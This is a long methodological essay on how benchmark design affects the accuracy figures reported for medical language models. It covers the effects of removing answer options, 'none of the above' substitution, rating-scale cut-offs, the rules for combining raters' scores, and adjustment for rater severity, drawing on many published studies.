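Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to normal. So the models have trouble rejecting all the other options, not understanding the phrase. Scores fell much less in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed.

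The same team then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. Its accuracy when that option was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. Its knowledge had barely changed, so much of the original loss must have come from a bias against choosing "none of the above". But the training partly replaced this bias with another, as accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none of the above" was a wrong option.

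The test by Bedi and colleagues therefore measures at least two things at once, how much a model relies on seeing the right answer and how readily it rejects a whole list. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests an explanation that covers both. A model that picks whichever option seems least wrong will do well on ordinary questions and badly when every specific option is wrong. In that study, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored above 48.5% when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

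### The rebuilt Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues made several such changes on a much larger scale. They collected 38,431 five-option questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, some also in English, and altered 26,077 of them. They made some questions open-ended and, in others, replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct". The remaining changes affected questions whose options were combinations.

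One of these questions lists three statements about the complications of chemotherapy and asks which are true. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A model that knows only that statement 3 is false can cross out three options. Both remaining options include statement 2, so it must be true, and the model has only statement 1 to decide. The altered version has no options, so the model has to judge all three statements, which could be true or false in eight combinations. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

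The table shows results for two of the 21 models on the Polish-language final exam for medical graduates. Each row covers a different group of questions.

| Change to the question | Qwen3.5-122B, before and after (%) | MedGemma-27B, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name every true statement, with no list of combinations | 84.0 to 62.8 | 65.6 to 29.5 |
| Select every correct option, with no "A and B are correct" | 82.5 to 55.3 | 68.3 to 22.8 |
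| "None of the answers is correct" replaces the right answer | 88.3 to 52.8 | 75.7 to 10.2 |

Across all the exams, these three changes lowered the average of Qwen3.5-122B, the best model in the study, from 77.28% to 46.97%. On the open-ended questions, which aren't included in that lower average, the same model scored 63.1% on average, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader. MedGemma-27B averaged 43.3% on the open-ended questions and 14.1% on the altered questions.

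Both models did better with no options than with altered ones. The comparison is not clean, because the researchers used different questions for the open-ended test, choosing ones that seemed answerable without a list. But it suggests that the alterations did more than take away help, since they also made the marking stricter and added an option that many models avoid. MedGemma-27B's 10.2% in the last row is about half of what random picking among five options would give, which suggests that its low score comes more from avoiding the added option than from not knowing the answers.

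By contrast, the accuracy of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish-language final exam when "none of the answers is correct" became the right choice. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to overfitting towards that option. It was right every time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. People would easily notice this pattern, which is why *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) did not give human test-takers an exam of this kind.

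### The order of the options

Some models also favour a particular letter regardless of the text beside it, and some favour a position in the list, so reordering the options can change an answer. These preferences don't explain why options raise scores, because if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that leans towards A gains on the questions where A is right and loses on the others. Order effects mostly make a score less reliable. The radiation oncology study therefore ran five versions of its exam with shuffled options and reported the average and the spread.

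The prompt can create a similar bias. An earlier study of the Polish exams told models to reply in the form "Correct answer is B", and Lasik and colleagues found that this biased models towards B. When they removed the sample answer and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, the change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 38.9, depending on the model.

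Letter bias explains only part of that increase. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 2.4% to 78.5% on the English version of the final medical exam. A model that answered B every time would have scored about 20%, so most of Qwen3.5-9B's earlier replies were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

### Questions that need their options

The remaining causes lie in the test. Deleting the options can change what a question asks, and the answer key stays the same.

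An example from Lasik and colleagues' open-ended set describes a 36-year-old woman who has had several children. She has had heavy, painful periods for years, with fatigue and frequent urination. She is pale, and an examination finds a tumour the size of a four-month pregnancy. The question asks what laboratory results and diagnosis to expect. The answer key gives "anaemia, uterine myomas".

In the original question, each of the five options paired either anaemia or a normal blood count with one of three diagnoses: myomas, pregnancy or a simple ovarian cyst. A test-taker could tell from the options that "laboratory results" meant the blood count, and that one word about it was enough. The options also limited the diagnosis to three very different conditions.

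Now imagine four free-text answers:

- "Iron-deficiency anaemia and fibroids" is right, because fibroids are myomas, but it shares only one word with the key.
- "Anaemia and a benign tumour of the uterus" is true but less specific than the key. Nothing in the question says how specific the answer should be.
- "A negative pregnancy test and fibroids" has the right diagnosis and a reasonable laboratory result, but not the result that the key asks for.
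- "Anaemia and adenomyosis" names another condition that causes heavy, painful periods and an enlarged uterus. It is less likely with a mass this large, but the original options excluded it without the test-taker having to consider it.

A model that gave any of the last three answers could well have chosen the right option from the list. If a grader rejects those answers, the lower score will look like an effect of removing the options, even though the model's knowledge of the case may be the same.

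Such problems are common enough to matter. The researchers had filtered out open-ended Polish questions that seemed to depend on their options, but six medical experts judging the answers still marked the question as invalid in 167 of 1,200 judgements. A senior physician then examined 74 answers on which one expert had disagreed with seven model graders. For three of them, the answer key was outdated. Of the other 71, 20 fit a valid reading of the question that differed from the key's, and 12 were less specific than the key when the question hadn't said how much detail to give. Three of the 20 were answers to questions that asked for the incorrect statement, where the models had no statements to choose from and made up false ones.

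These shares apply only to disputed answers, and many of the disputes involved one expert whose judgements the researchers later excluded. Without that expert, the two problems account for 14 of 43 cases. The experts accepted 19 of the 20 alternative readings, while the model graders usually rejected them, so a model grader with a single key tends to make the open-ended score too low on questions like these. Over all 743 valid answers, however, the study's model grader was more lenient than the experts, marking 270 correct against their 220. Model graders tended to overlook mistakes in medical terms and unnecessary detail, while the experts usually penalised those mistakes.

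Replacing the right answer can also make a question ambiguous. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question that asks what an unborn animal is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", and another option is "an embryo". If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, nearly a third of the questions failed the clinician's check after the replacement.

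Faulty keys, by contrast, explain little of the gap, since they lower scores in both formats.

### How much each cause explains

Guessing is the easiest cause to separate, because the calculation needs only the open-ended score and the number of options. It accounts for about 12 of the 31 points. Tests that hide the question give a rough estimate of how much the cues in the options add. The estimate is about 3 points using the FreeMedQA average and about 11 using DeepSeek-V3's options-only score on the Glianorex questions, though 11 is probably too high for exam questions written by people. Both estimates come from older models and other question sets.

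This leaves 8 to 16 points to be explained by elimination, recognition, conversion faults, shorter replies and grading errors together. Conversion faults could explain a large part of that on MedMCQA, where models lost much less accuracy when Fang and colleagues used only diagnostic questions.

None of these experiments separates elimination from recognition. A new experiment could have a model answer in free text, then show it the options and record which ones it rejects and why it changes its answer. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer, so a better test might also vary the wrong options. If accuracy fell sharply when the wrong options became harder to rule out, elimination would explain much of the higher score, but if accuracy hardly changed, recognition would be the better explanation.

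## How rating scales turn free-text answers into accuracy figures

A rater usually scores each free-text answer, often from 1 to 5, and researchers then need a rule for converting the scores into an accuracy figure. The choice of rule alone can change that figure by more than 31 points, which was the average drop in accuracy across twelve models when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options.

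### One set of ratings, five accuracy figures

Suppose a rater scores 100 answers and gives 40 fives, 30 fours, 15 threes, 10 twos and 5 ones. A marking rule assigns each score a credit from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Accuracy is the total credit divided by the number of answers.

| Marking rule | Credit for a 1 | For a 2 | For a 3 | For a 4 | For a 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 5 counts as correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
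| 4 and above count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 3 and above count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| Mean score divided by 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 78% |
| (Mean score − 1) divided by 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 72.5% |

Dividing the mean by 5 is the easiest rule to get wrong. The mean here is 3.9, and 3.9 / 5 looks like a natural way to get a percentage, but a model whose answers all scored 1 would still get 20%. On a 3-point scale it would get 33%. To make the worst possible result 0%, the lowest score $L$ has to come off both the mean $m$ and the highest score $H$:

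$$\frac{m - L}{H - L}$$

This rescaled mean is the average of the accuracy figures at every possible cut-off. In the example, accuracy is 95% if scores of 2 or more count as correct, 85% for 3 or more, 70% for 4 or more and 40% for 5 alone, and these figures average 72.5%. Anyone who reports this mean is therefore choosing to give every step on the scale equal weight.

If the same model gets 80% on the multiple-choice version of the test, removing the options lowers its accuracy by 40 points under the strictest rule in the table and raises it by 5 points under the most lenient. Grading each free-text answer as right or wrong also requires choosing a cut-off, either in the grader's instructions or by the grader's own judgement.

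### Real answers under different cut-offs

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, put 20 questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy to five chatbots in November 2025. An obstetrician-gynaecologist rated each answer for factual accuracy. A score of 5 meant no factual errors, a 4 meant minor omissions or imprecision, and a 3 meant factual errors that would not directly cause harm. No answer received either of the two lowest scores, which were for misleading or harmful answers.

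The table applies the five rules to the published counts and means.

| Model | Only 5 (%) | 4 and above (%) | 3 and above (%) | Mean / 5 (%) | (Mean − 1) / 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96.3 |
| Doubao | 20 | 95 | 100 | 83 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek | 10 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 77.5 |
| Gemini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 75.0 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 0 | 10 | 100 | 62 | 52.5 |

The rater gave all 20 of Gemini's answers a 4. Gemini ties with GPT-5 for first place at 100% if the cut-off is 4, and ties for last place at 0% if it is 5. Doubao and DeepSeek also switch order between the two cut-offs. One rater and 20 questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but changing the cut-off can reorder models in a study of any size if many scores are just below or just above it.

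A study of hip replacement guidelines shows the same effect. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues, 2026) tested five products on 26 questions between November 2024 and February 2025. Three orthopaedic surgeons agreed on whether to rate each answer poor, moderate, good or excellent. The researchers had decided in advance to count good and excellent answers as agreeing with the guideline. By that rule, GPT-4 scored 96% and Consensus Premium, a product that answers from research papers, scored 58%. The published means imply that if only excellent answers had counted, GPT-4 would have scored 65% and Consensus Premium 4%.

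Fixing the cut-off in advance, as Alalman and colleagues did, stops researchers from trying several and reporting the one that gives the most striking result, but the chosen cut-off may still be wrong.

### What studies use

Researchers have not settled on a scale for rating free-text answers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged models' answers to health questions. The studies date from 2023 to July 2025, and all but one tested ChatGPT.

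Scales ranged from 3 to 12 points. The 5-point scale was the most common (24 studies), followed by the 6-point scale (six) and the 3-point scale (five). One study each used 4, 10 and 12 points. Another 23 studies used rubrics their researchers had written. Some studies appear under more than one scale, and the review puts 14 studies that combined several methods in a separate category. A few of those 14 also used a 5-point scale, so 24 is a minimum.

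The studies also defined "accuracy" differently. Factual correctness was part of the definition in 45 studies, agreement with clinical guidelines in 12, the quality of the supporting evidence or sources in 10, and whether the information was up to date in four. A study could use several of these definitions, and five studies didn't define their measures.

Raters using these definitions can grade the same answer differently. For example, a chatbot might recommend a drug that treats the disease but that current guidelines reserve for patients who can't take a newer one. That answer could pass a check of its facts but fail a check against the guidelines. Two studies that both report 80% accuracy may therefore have measured different things, even if they used the same scale and cut-off.

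### The same answers marked in two ways

The effect of a marking rule is easiest to see when the same raters apply two rules to the same answers, as in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* (Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025). The study tested four configurations of an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on 15 questions about hepatitis C. One had no help, one received the most relevant paragraph of a European treatment guideline, one received the ten most relevant paragraphs, and one had extra training on guideline text.

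Two groups of four liver specialists rated the answers without knowing which configuration had produced them. One group had helped write the guideline, and the other worked at a hospital in Milan. Each specialist scored every answer from 0 to 10 and marked it yes or no, where yes meant the answer was entirely correct, informative and free of invented content.

| Configuration | Guideline authors, mean out of 10 | Guideline authors, yes (%) | Hospital specialists, mean out of 10 | Hospital specialists, yes (%) |
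|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.4 | 37 | 7.23 | 50 |
| One paragraph | 8.1 | 82 | 7.38 | 60 |
| Ten paragraphs | 9.45 | 92 | 8.40 | 93 |
| Extra training | 8.3 | 72 | 8.25 | 77 |

Based on guideline authors' ratings, unaided GPT-4 Turbo was 64% accurate by mean score and 37% accurate by the share of answers rated "yes". Both figures are fair summaries, since many of its answers were mostly but not entirely right. The choice of measure also changes how much the guideline text seems to help. Providing ten paragraphs of it raised the mean score by the equivalent of 30.5 percentage points and the share of "yes" ratings by 55 points.

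Of the two middle configurations, the guideline authors gave the version with extra training a slightly higher mean score but fewer yes verdicts than the version with one paragraph. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the spread of the scores suggests an explanation. Scores for the one-paragraph version varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.13 compared with 2.03. If the answers that received a yes averaged 9.5 for both versions, the rest averaged about 2 for the one-paragraph version and about 5 for the version with extra training. So the one-paragraph version was probably wrong less often but further off when it was wrong, perhaps because it had retrieved the wrong paragraph. Larger errors lower a mean score, but a yes-or-no rule counts all wrong answers the same.

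Raters also applied the yes-or-no verdict less strictly than its definition required. The hospital specialists gave a yes in 56 of their 60 verdicts on the ten-paragraph version, yet their mean score for it was only 8.40. Even if the four rejected answers had all scored 0, the other 56 would have averaged 9.0. Only a 10 on this scale means no discernible errors, so these specialists often said yes to answers they had also marked as slightly inaccurate. The guideline authors gave the same version about as many yes verdicts but a much higher mean score. A yes-or-no question therefore leaves each rater to choose a cut-off on the scale, and the two groups seem to have chosen different ones.

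### Partial credit

Diagnosis questions raise a further problem, because a model can name the right disease as its second or third guess. Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department*, gave models 80 cases from a children's hospital in August 2024 and asked for one main diagnosis and two alternatives. They awarded credit as follows:

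- 1 point for the correct main diagnosis
- 0.75 if the correct diagnosis was among the alternatives
- 0.5 if the main diagnosis was right but imprecise
- 0.25 if an alternative was right but imprecise
- 0 if everything was wrong

ChatGPT-4o earned 72.5 out of 80 points, or 91%, and got only four cases completely wrong. If any credit counted as correct, its accuracy would be 95%. The other 76 answers lost 3.5 points in total, which could mean that 14 answers lost a quarter of a point each, or that as few as five lost more. ChatGPT-4o therefore gave a precise and correct main diagnosis in 62 to 71 cases, or 78% to 89%.

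The order of the credits is also debatable. In the invented thyroid case from the first section, the answer is subacute thyroiditis. A model that gave "thyroiditis" as its main diagnosis would presumably earn 0.5. A model that put Graves disease first and subacute thyroiditis second would earn 0.75, although a doctor who acted on its main diagnosis would be treating the wrong disease. Giving more credit to the exact name makes sense if the list is meant to remind a doctor of possibilities, but less sense if someone is going to act on the first answer.

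Zandi, Fahey and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on simulated eye complaints in June 2023. *Exploring Diagnostic Precision and Triage Proficiency* reports the results under both ways of counting. With the more detailed of two sets of prompts, GPT-4 named the correct diagnosis as the most likely one in 65.0% of cases and Bard in 55.0%. When a mention anywhere in the response was enough, the figures were 92.5% and 72.5%. The more generous rule doubled GPT-4's lead from 10 percentage points to 20. Under that rule, listing more possible causes would raise a model's score even if it were no better at judging which cause is most likely.

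The ophthalmologists in that study also answered some questions on a 4-point scale. The researchers then counted scores of 3 and 4 as "agree" and scores of 1 and 2 as "disagree". This makes the results easy to read, but it treats a 2 and a 3 as opposites and a 3 and a 4 as the same. Two models could have the same agreement rate even if one received only 4s and the other only 3s.

### Combining several raters

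When several people rate the same answer, researchers need another rule to combine their verdicts. Suppose each of $n$ raters passes an answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. With three raters, the chance that the answer passes is

- $p^3$ if all three must pass it
- $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$ if a majority is enough
- $1 - (1-p)^3$ if a single pass is enough

With $p = 0.8$, the three rules give 51%, 90% and 99% for three raters, and 33%, 94% and nearly 100% for five. Adding raters makes a unanimity rule harsher and a one-pass rule more lenient, so a study with a larger panel can report a different accuracy for the same answers even if its raters are no stricter.

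A majority rule can also widen the gap between two models. If raters pass one model's answers with probability 0.8 and another's with probability 0.4, a single rater would on average report a gap of 40 points. A majority of three raters would on average pass 89.6% of the first model's answers and 35.2% of the second's, a gap of 54.4 points.

Real raters' judgments are not independent, because some answers are plainly right and others plainly wrong. If every rater passed the same 80% of answers and failed the rest, all three rules would give an accuracy of 80%. The rules differ only on answers where raters disagree.

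*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models, all released in 2025, rated the medical accuracy of 300 exam questions from 1 to 5. The models rated questions rather than answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Every question had already passed a check that required at least four of the six models to give it a 3 or higher. A majority gave 99% of the questions a 4 or higher, and 77.3% a 5. Requiring a 5 from all six models instead of a majority lowered the pass rate by 51 percentage points, to 26.3%.

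A majority rule needs at least three raters, but 22 of the 71 studies counted in the review by Yang and colleagues had only one or two. In the eye-complaint study, a third ophthalmologist decided when the two raters disagreed. For yes-or-no verdicts, this gives the same result as a majority of three, but with $p = 0.8$ the third rater has to read only 32% of the answers.

On a scale with more than two points, three raters can give three different scores. Faneli, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model*, had three glaucoma specialists rate answers to 35 patient questions as good, borderline or poor. Each answer received its most common rating, or poor if all three ratings differed. The researchers also added up each answer's three scores, for a total from 3 to 9.

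ChatGPT 4.0 had an average total score of 7.9, and a small model with access to ophthalmology texts had 7.4 (the paper's abstract swaps the two scores). These averages can be converted into accuracy figures in several ways.

| Marking rule | ChatGPT 4.0 (%) | Small model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rating is good | 74 | 57 | 17 |
| Mean total divided by 9 | 88 | 82 | 6 |
| (Mean total − 3) divided by 6 | 82 | 73 | 9 |
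| Combined rating is good or borderline | 94 | 89 | 6 |

The difference between the models was not statistically significant in either of the paper's analyses. But a reader who saw only the 17-point gap would probably get a different impression from one who saw only the 6-point gap.

Taking the lowest score when raters disagree is a cautious choice that makes sense when a missed error could hurt someone, but it means one severe rater can decide an answer's score. Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, used such a rule for most of the 150 questions on Chinese medicine that they put to eight models. Five experts scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the answer received the majority score. If four or more experts disagreed, it received the lowest of the five scores. Under a rule like this, scores of 5, 4, 4, 3 and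 1 could become a 1, although their median is 4 and their mean is 3.4.

That study's medians also don't quite fit its stated rule. A majority score or a lowest score is always a whole number, so the median over a set of questions must be a whole number or end in .5, but the published medians include 4.30 and 2.20. Some averaging must also have taken place, and a reader can't tell how often the lowest score was used.

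### What the points on a scale mean

These calculations take the scores as given, but a score of 3 has a clear meaning only if raters know how it differs from a 2 and a 4. Yang and colleagues found studies whose raters interpreted the same criteria differently or had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart. When a scale doesn't describe a score, raters rely on their own experience to decide which answers should get it.

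Labels help only if they describe something a rater can check. The hepatitis C study labeled every score from 0 to 10, but a 7 meant minor errors, an 8 meant very slight inaccuracies and a 9 meant almost no inaccuracies. Two specialists could agree completely about what was wrong with an answer, yet one could give it a 7 and the other a 9.

Raters who are unsure tend to choose the middle of the scale. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, note that a middle score can also mean that the rater has lost interest, and nobody can tell the two apart afterwards. In the example of 100 answers, suppose a hesitant rater changes ten 4s and five 2s to 3s. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60% with a cut-off of 4 and rises from 85% to 90% with a cut-off of 3. The rescaled mean falls only from 72.5% to 71.3%. A scale with an even number of points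 has no middle score, but it forces a rater who thinks an answer is half right to score it as more right than wrong, or the reverse.

Once an answer gets the top rating, a better answer can't score higher. In the Chinese medicine study, Zhao and colleagues report a median of 5 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on one group of 40 questions in English, but means of 3.40 and 4.10, respectively. As models improve, most of the remaining room on the scale disappears, and a scale that could separate the models of 2023 may give nearly all fives to those of late 2026.

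The steps between scores are rarely equal either. On the scale that Liu and colleagues used, a drop from 5 to 4 means an answer has a minor omission, whereas a drop from 3 to 2 means it could mislead a patient. A mean counts each drop as one point. A model that scores 4 on every answer and a model that scores 5 on half its answers and 3 on the rest both average 4, but only the second makes factual errors, in half its answers.

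A statistical model that uses only the order of the scores avoids assuming that the steps between them are equal. Using such a model, Alalman and colleagues estimated that the odds of a higher accuracy rating were 51.8 times as great for GPT-4o as for Consensus Premium. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12.4 to 215.9, and an odds ratio can't be compared directly with a multiple-choice percentage.

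Several of these scales also measure things other than accuracy. In the glaucoma study, an answer was poor if its errors could seriously mislead or harm a patient and borderline if its errors probably wouldn't. A large mistake about the history of a treatment could therefore score higher than a small mistake about a dose. This is a reasonable way to judge advice for patients, but the score partly measures danger. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* (2026), a study of answers to dental patients, combined scientific correctness, completeness, safety and the potential to mislead into a single 5-point score for clinical accuracy. A correct but short answer can lose points on such a scale, and readers can't tell why from the score alone.

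Combining accuracy and completeness into one score can hide differences between them. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (2026), ten rheumatologists rated advice on pregnancy and family planning for women with rheumatic diseases. Gemini averaged 4.01 for accuracy, 4.17 for safety and 3.46 for completeness. If completeness were part of the accuracy score, Gemini would look less accurate than its raters thought it was. This matters particularly for comparisons with multiple-choice tests, where a model can't lose marks for leaving something out.

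### Fine scales or coarse ones

Giuffrè and colleagues argue for fine scales because their specialists agreed more closely on scores from 0 to 10 than on yes-or-no verdicts. They conclude that forcing a choice between yes and no can introduce error. For the ten-paragraph version, the guideline authors' agreement was 0.83 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.41 on the yes-or-no question, where 1 is perfect agreement.

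The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The two figures are different statistics, an intraclass correlation for the scores and a kappa for the verdicts, so they are not directly comparable. The intraclass correlation treats a 7 and an 8 as partial agreement, while the kappa used here counts only exact matches. The advantage also largely disappears among the hospital specialists, whose agreement was about the same by both measures for three of the four configurations (0.24 and 0.24 with no help, 0.41 and 0.43 with one paragraph, and 0.47 and 0.41 with extra training).

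A better argument for fine scales is that they record whether a failed answer was nearly right or made no sense, which a yes-or-no grade leaves out. In the hepatitis C study, only the long scale could show that unaided GPT-4 Turbo was usually somewhere near the right answer.

Coarse scales may lose little information, because the extra points on longer scales may not carry much. Borisov and colleagues had six language models grade summaries of patient records on scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points. One of the models, Mistral, scored the completeness of the same summary as 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, although it listed the same faults each time. If the lowest score on each scale counts as 0% and the highest as 100%, those ratings are 67%, 75%, 83% and 33%. Inconsistencies like this occurred on every scale but were more marked on the 7- and 10-point scales.

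No scale length gave clearly better agreement between model graders and radiologists, though the 5-point and 10-point scales tended to do best overall by small margins. Describing every point on the scale didn't help the model graders either, and agreement was usually highest when the instructions described only the two ends. But the radiologists had used a 5-point scale with only the two ends described, so a model grader with the same instructions had an advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence against describing every point, and it offers little evidence about human raters, who may well need the descriptions more.

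*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared rating scales outside medicine. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models agreed with the people most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the 0 to 5 scale allowed distinctions just as fine as the others. The difference must have come from how people and models use the numbers, not from how many there were. The paper also cites earlier research in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse ones, so the evidence on human raters is mixed.

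None of this shows that a 10-point scale is generally better than a 5-point one. For an accuracy figure, the most important boundary is the cut-off, and raters need a clear description of what falls on each side of it. Extra points help show how wrong the wrong answers are, but they add little to the accuracy figure because applying a cut-off discards most of that detail.

Publishing the number of answers at each score would solve many of the problems in this section with almost no extra work. The pregnancy study reported these numbers for its main cut-offs, so readers can calculate Gemini's accuracy as 0%, 75%, 80% or 100%, depending on the cut-off. When a paper gives only a mean or only a pass rate, readers usually can't calculate the accuracy at other cut-offs.

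## How clinicians differ as raters, and how agreement is measured

Two clinicians can apply the same marking rule to the same answers and report different accuracy. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, had two independent clinicians mark 50 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The answers came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model had received a conversation about health with half of the last message deleted, and an answer passed if it responded sensibly to the gap, for instance by asking for the missing details. One clinician passed 52% of the answers and the other passed 70%.

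The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 answers. Based on the published rates, the more lenient clinician passed 11 of the 13 disputed answers and the stricter one passed the other 2. If the two were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from a consistent difference in standards rather than occasional slips.

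### Kinds of rater error

The two clinicians differed in severity. Medical educators call severe examiners hawks and lenient ones doves, but a rater's severity can depend on the task. On the 42 answers to clinical questions, one clinician passed 48% and the other passed 71%. On the eight answers to requests for rewriting or administrative help, the clinician who had been stricter passed six and the other passed five. Eight answers are too few to establish that the clinicians' order of severity reversed, but a single severity figure for each rater could obscure such a reversal.

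Another error is the halo effect, in which one good quality raises all the marks. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a paper on practical medical exams, gives the example of a student whose good communication raises the marks for other skills. Similarly, a chatbot's clear, well-organised answer could get a higher accuracy score than its facts justify. Detailed instructions don't always prevent this. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* (McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) found that supervisors graded medical students' projects about half a grade higher than other markers did, despite a detailed marking schedule.

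A halo effect is hard to prove from ratings alone, because a good answer may really be good in every respect, but evidence against one is easier to find. In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction* (Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues, 2026), eight plastic surgeons scored three chatbots' answers to 40 patient questions from 1 to 5. Copilot had the highest mean scores for readability and informativeness but the lowest for accuracy, so the surgeons did not simply carry one impression over to the other scores.

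Some raters avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose one model deserves a mean score of 4.6 and another 2.8. A rater who moves every score halfway towards 3 will report 3.8 and 2.9, which halves the gap between them.

Raters can also drift, becoming stricter or more lenient as they work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of rating, adds that a mark may depend on the answers the rater saw just before it. If a rater marks all of one model's answers in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, drift will look like a difference between the models.

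Finally, raters may give credit for length or fluency. A long answer can seem thorough, and confident prose can make a mistake harder to notice. As a result, the worse model can score higher, as in the example in the first section.

### Separating quality from severity

Exam researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model to estimate how severe each rater is. For marks of pass or fail, it is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \delta - \lambda$$

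where $P$ is the probability that an answer passes, $\theta$ is the quality of the language model's answers, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question and $\lambda$ is the severity of the rater. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing. It is 0 when the answer has an even chance and 1 when the chance is 73%.

For a rating scale, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, gives the general form:

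$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k$$

This compares the chance of a score $k$ with the chance of the score just below it. The extra term $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of that step, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Suppose two language models are equally good, with $\theta - \delta = 1$ for both. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.33 marks model A, and a severe rater with a severity of 0.33 marks model B. Model A's log-odds of passing are 1.33, or a 79% chance, and model B's are 0.67, or a 66% chance. Model A's apparent lead of 13 percentage points comes entirely from the raters. If both raters had marked both models, each model would have averaged 73%.

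The figure of 0.33 is realistic. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) estimated this standard deviation of examiner severity from 142,030 marks in a practical exam for UK physicians. Two examiners watched every candidate perform each task and marked independently, so a consistent difference between their marks had to come from the examiners.

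Differences between examiners accounted for 12% of the systematic variation in marks, those between candidates for 87% and those between tasks for 1%. Adjusting for examiner severity would have changed the result for about 4% of the 10,145 candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing. Few results would have changed, partly because each candidate had ten examiners, whose severities tended to average out. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a communication skills exam where severity mattered much more, accounting for 44% of the variation in scores, while student ability accounted for only 10%.

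The Rasch model can adjust for severity only if the raters' work overlaps. If one clinician marks only model A and another marks only model B, differences between the clinicians can't be separated from differences between the models. The raters don't all have to mark together, because if one examines with a second, and the second with a third, the marks link all three. But the links are easy to lose. When McManus and colleagues analysed only two consecutive sittings of the exam, the examiners fell into 19 groups with no connection between them.

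Estimating an examiner's severity also takes a lot of marking. After 50 candidates, the estimate still had a standard error of 0.19, more than half the standard deviation between examiners. Severity is also only partly stable over time. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, severity in earlier and later sittings had a correlation of 0.60. Some of that instability is estimation error, but an adjustment based on old marks could still be wrong.

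In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the method to 15 people's ratings of news summaries, most of them written by older language models. T5 ranked first among the language models by raw score, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it after the researchers adjusted for rater effects. They fitted the statistical model separately for each source of summaries, and separate fits do not automatically share a scale, so the new ranking is not firm evidence about which model was best. The researchers also describe it as a demonstration of the method.

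A simpler solution is to have every rater score every answer. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams' creative proposals, four raters' mean scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because all four scored every submission, these differences cancelled out in comparisons between teams.

This works for mean scores but not always for accuracy figures that use a cut-off. A rater who is one point stricter throughout lowers every model's mean by one point, but has the same effect on accuracy as raising the cut-off by a point. In the pregnancy study in the previous section, raising the cut-off by a point moved Gemini from a tie for first to a tie for last.

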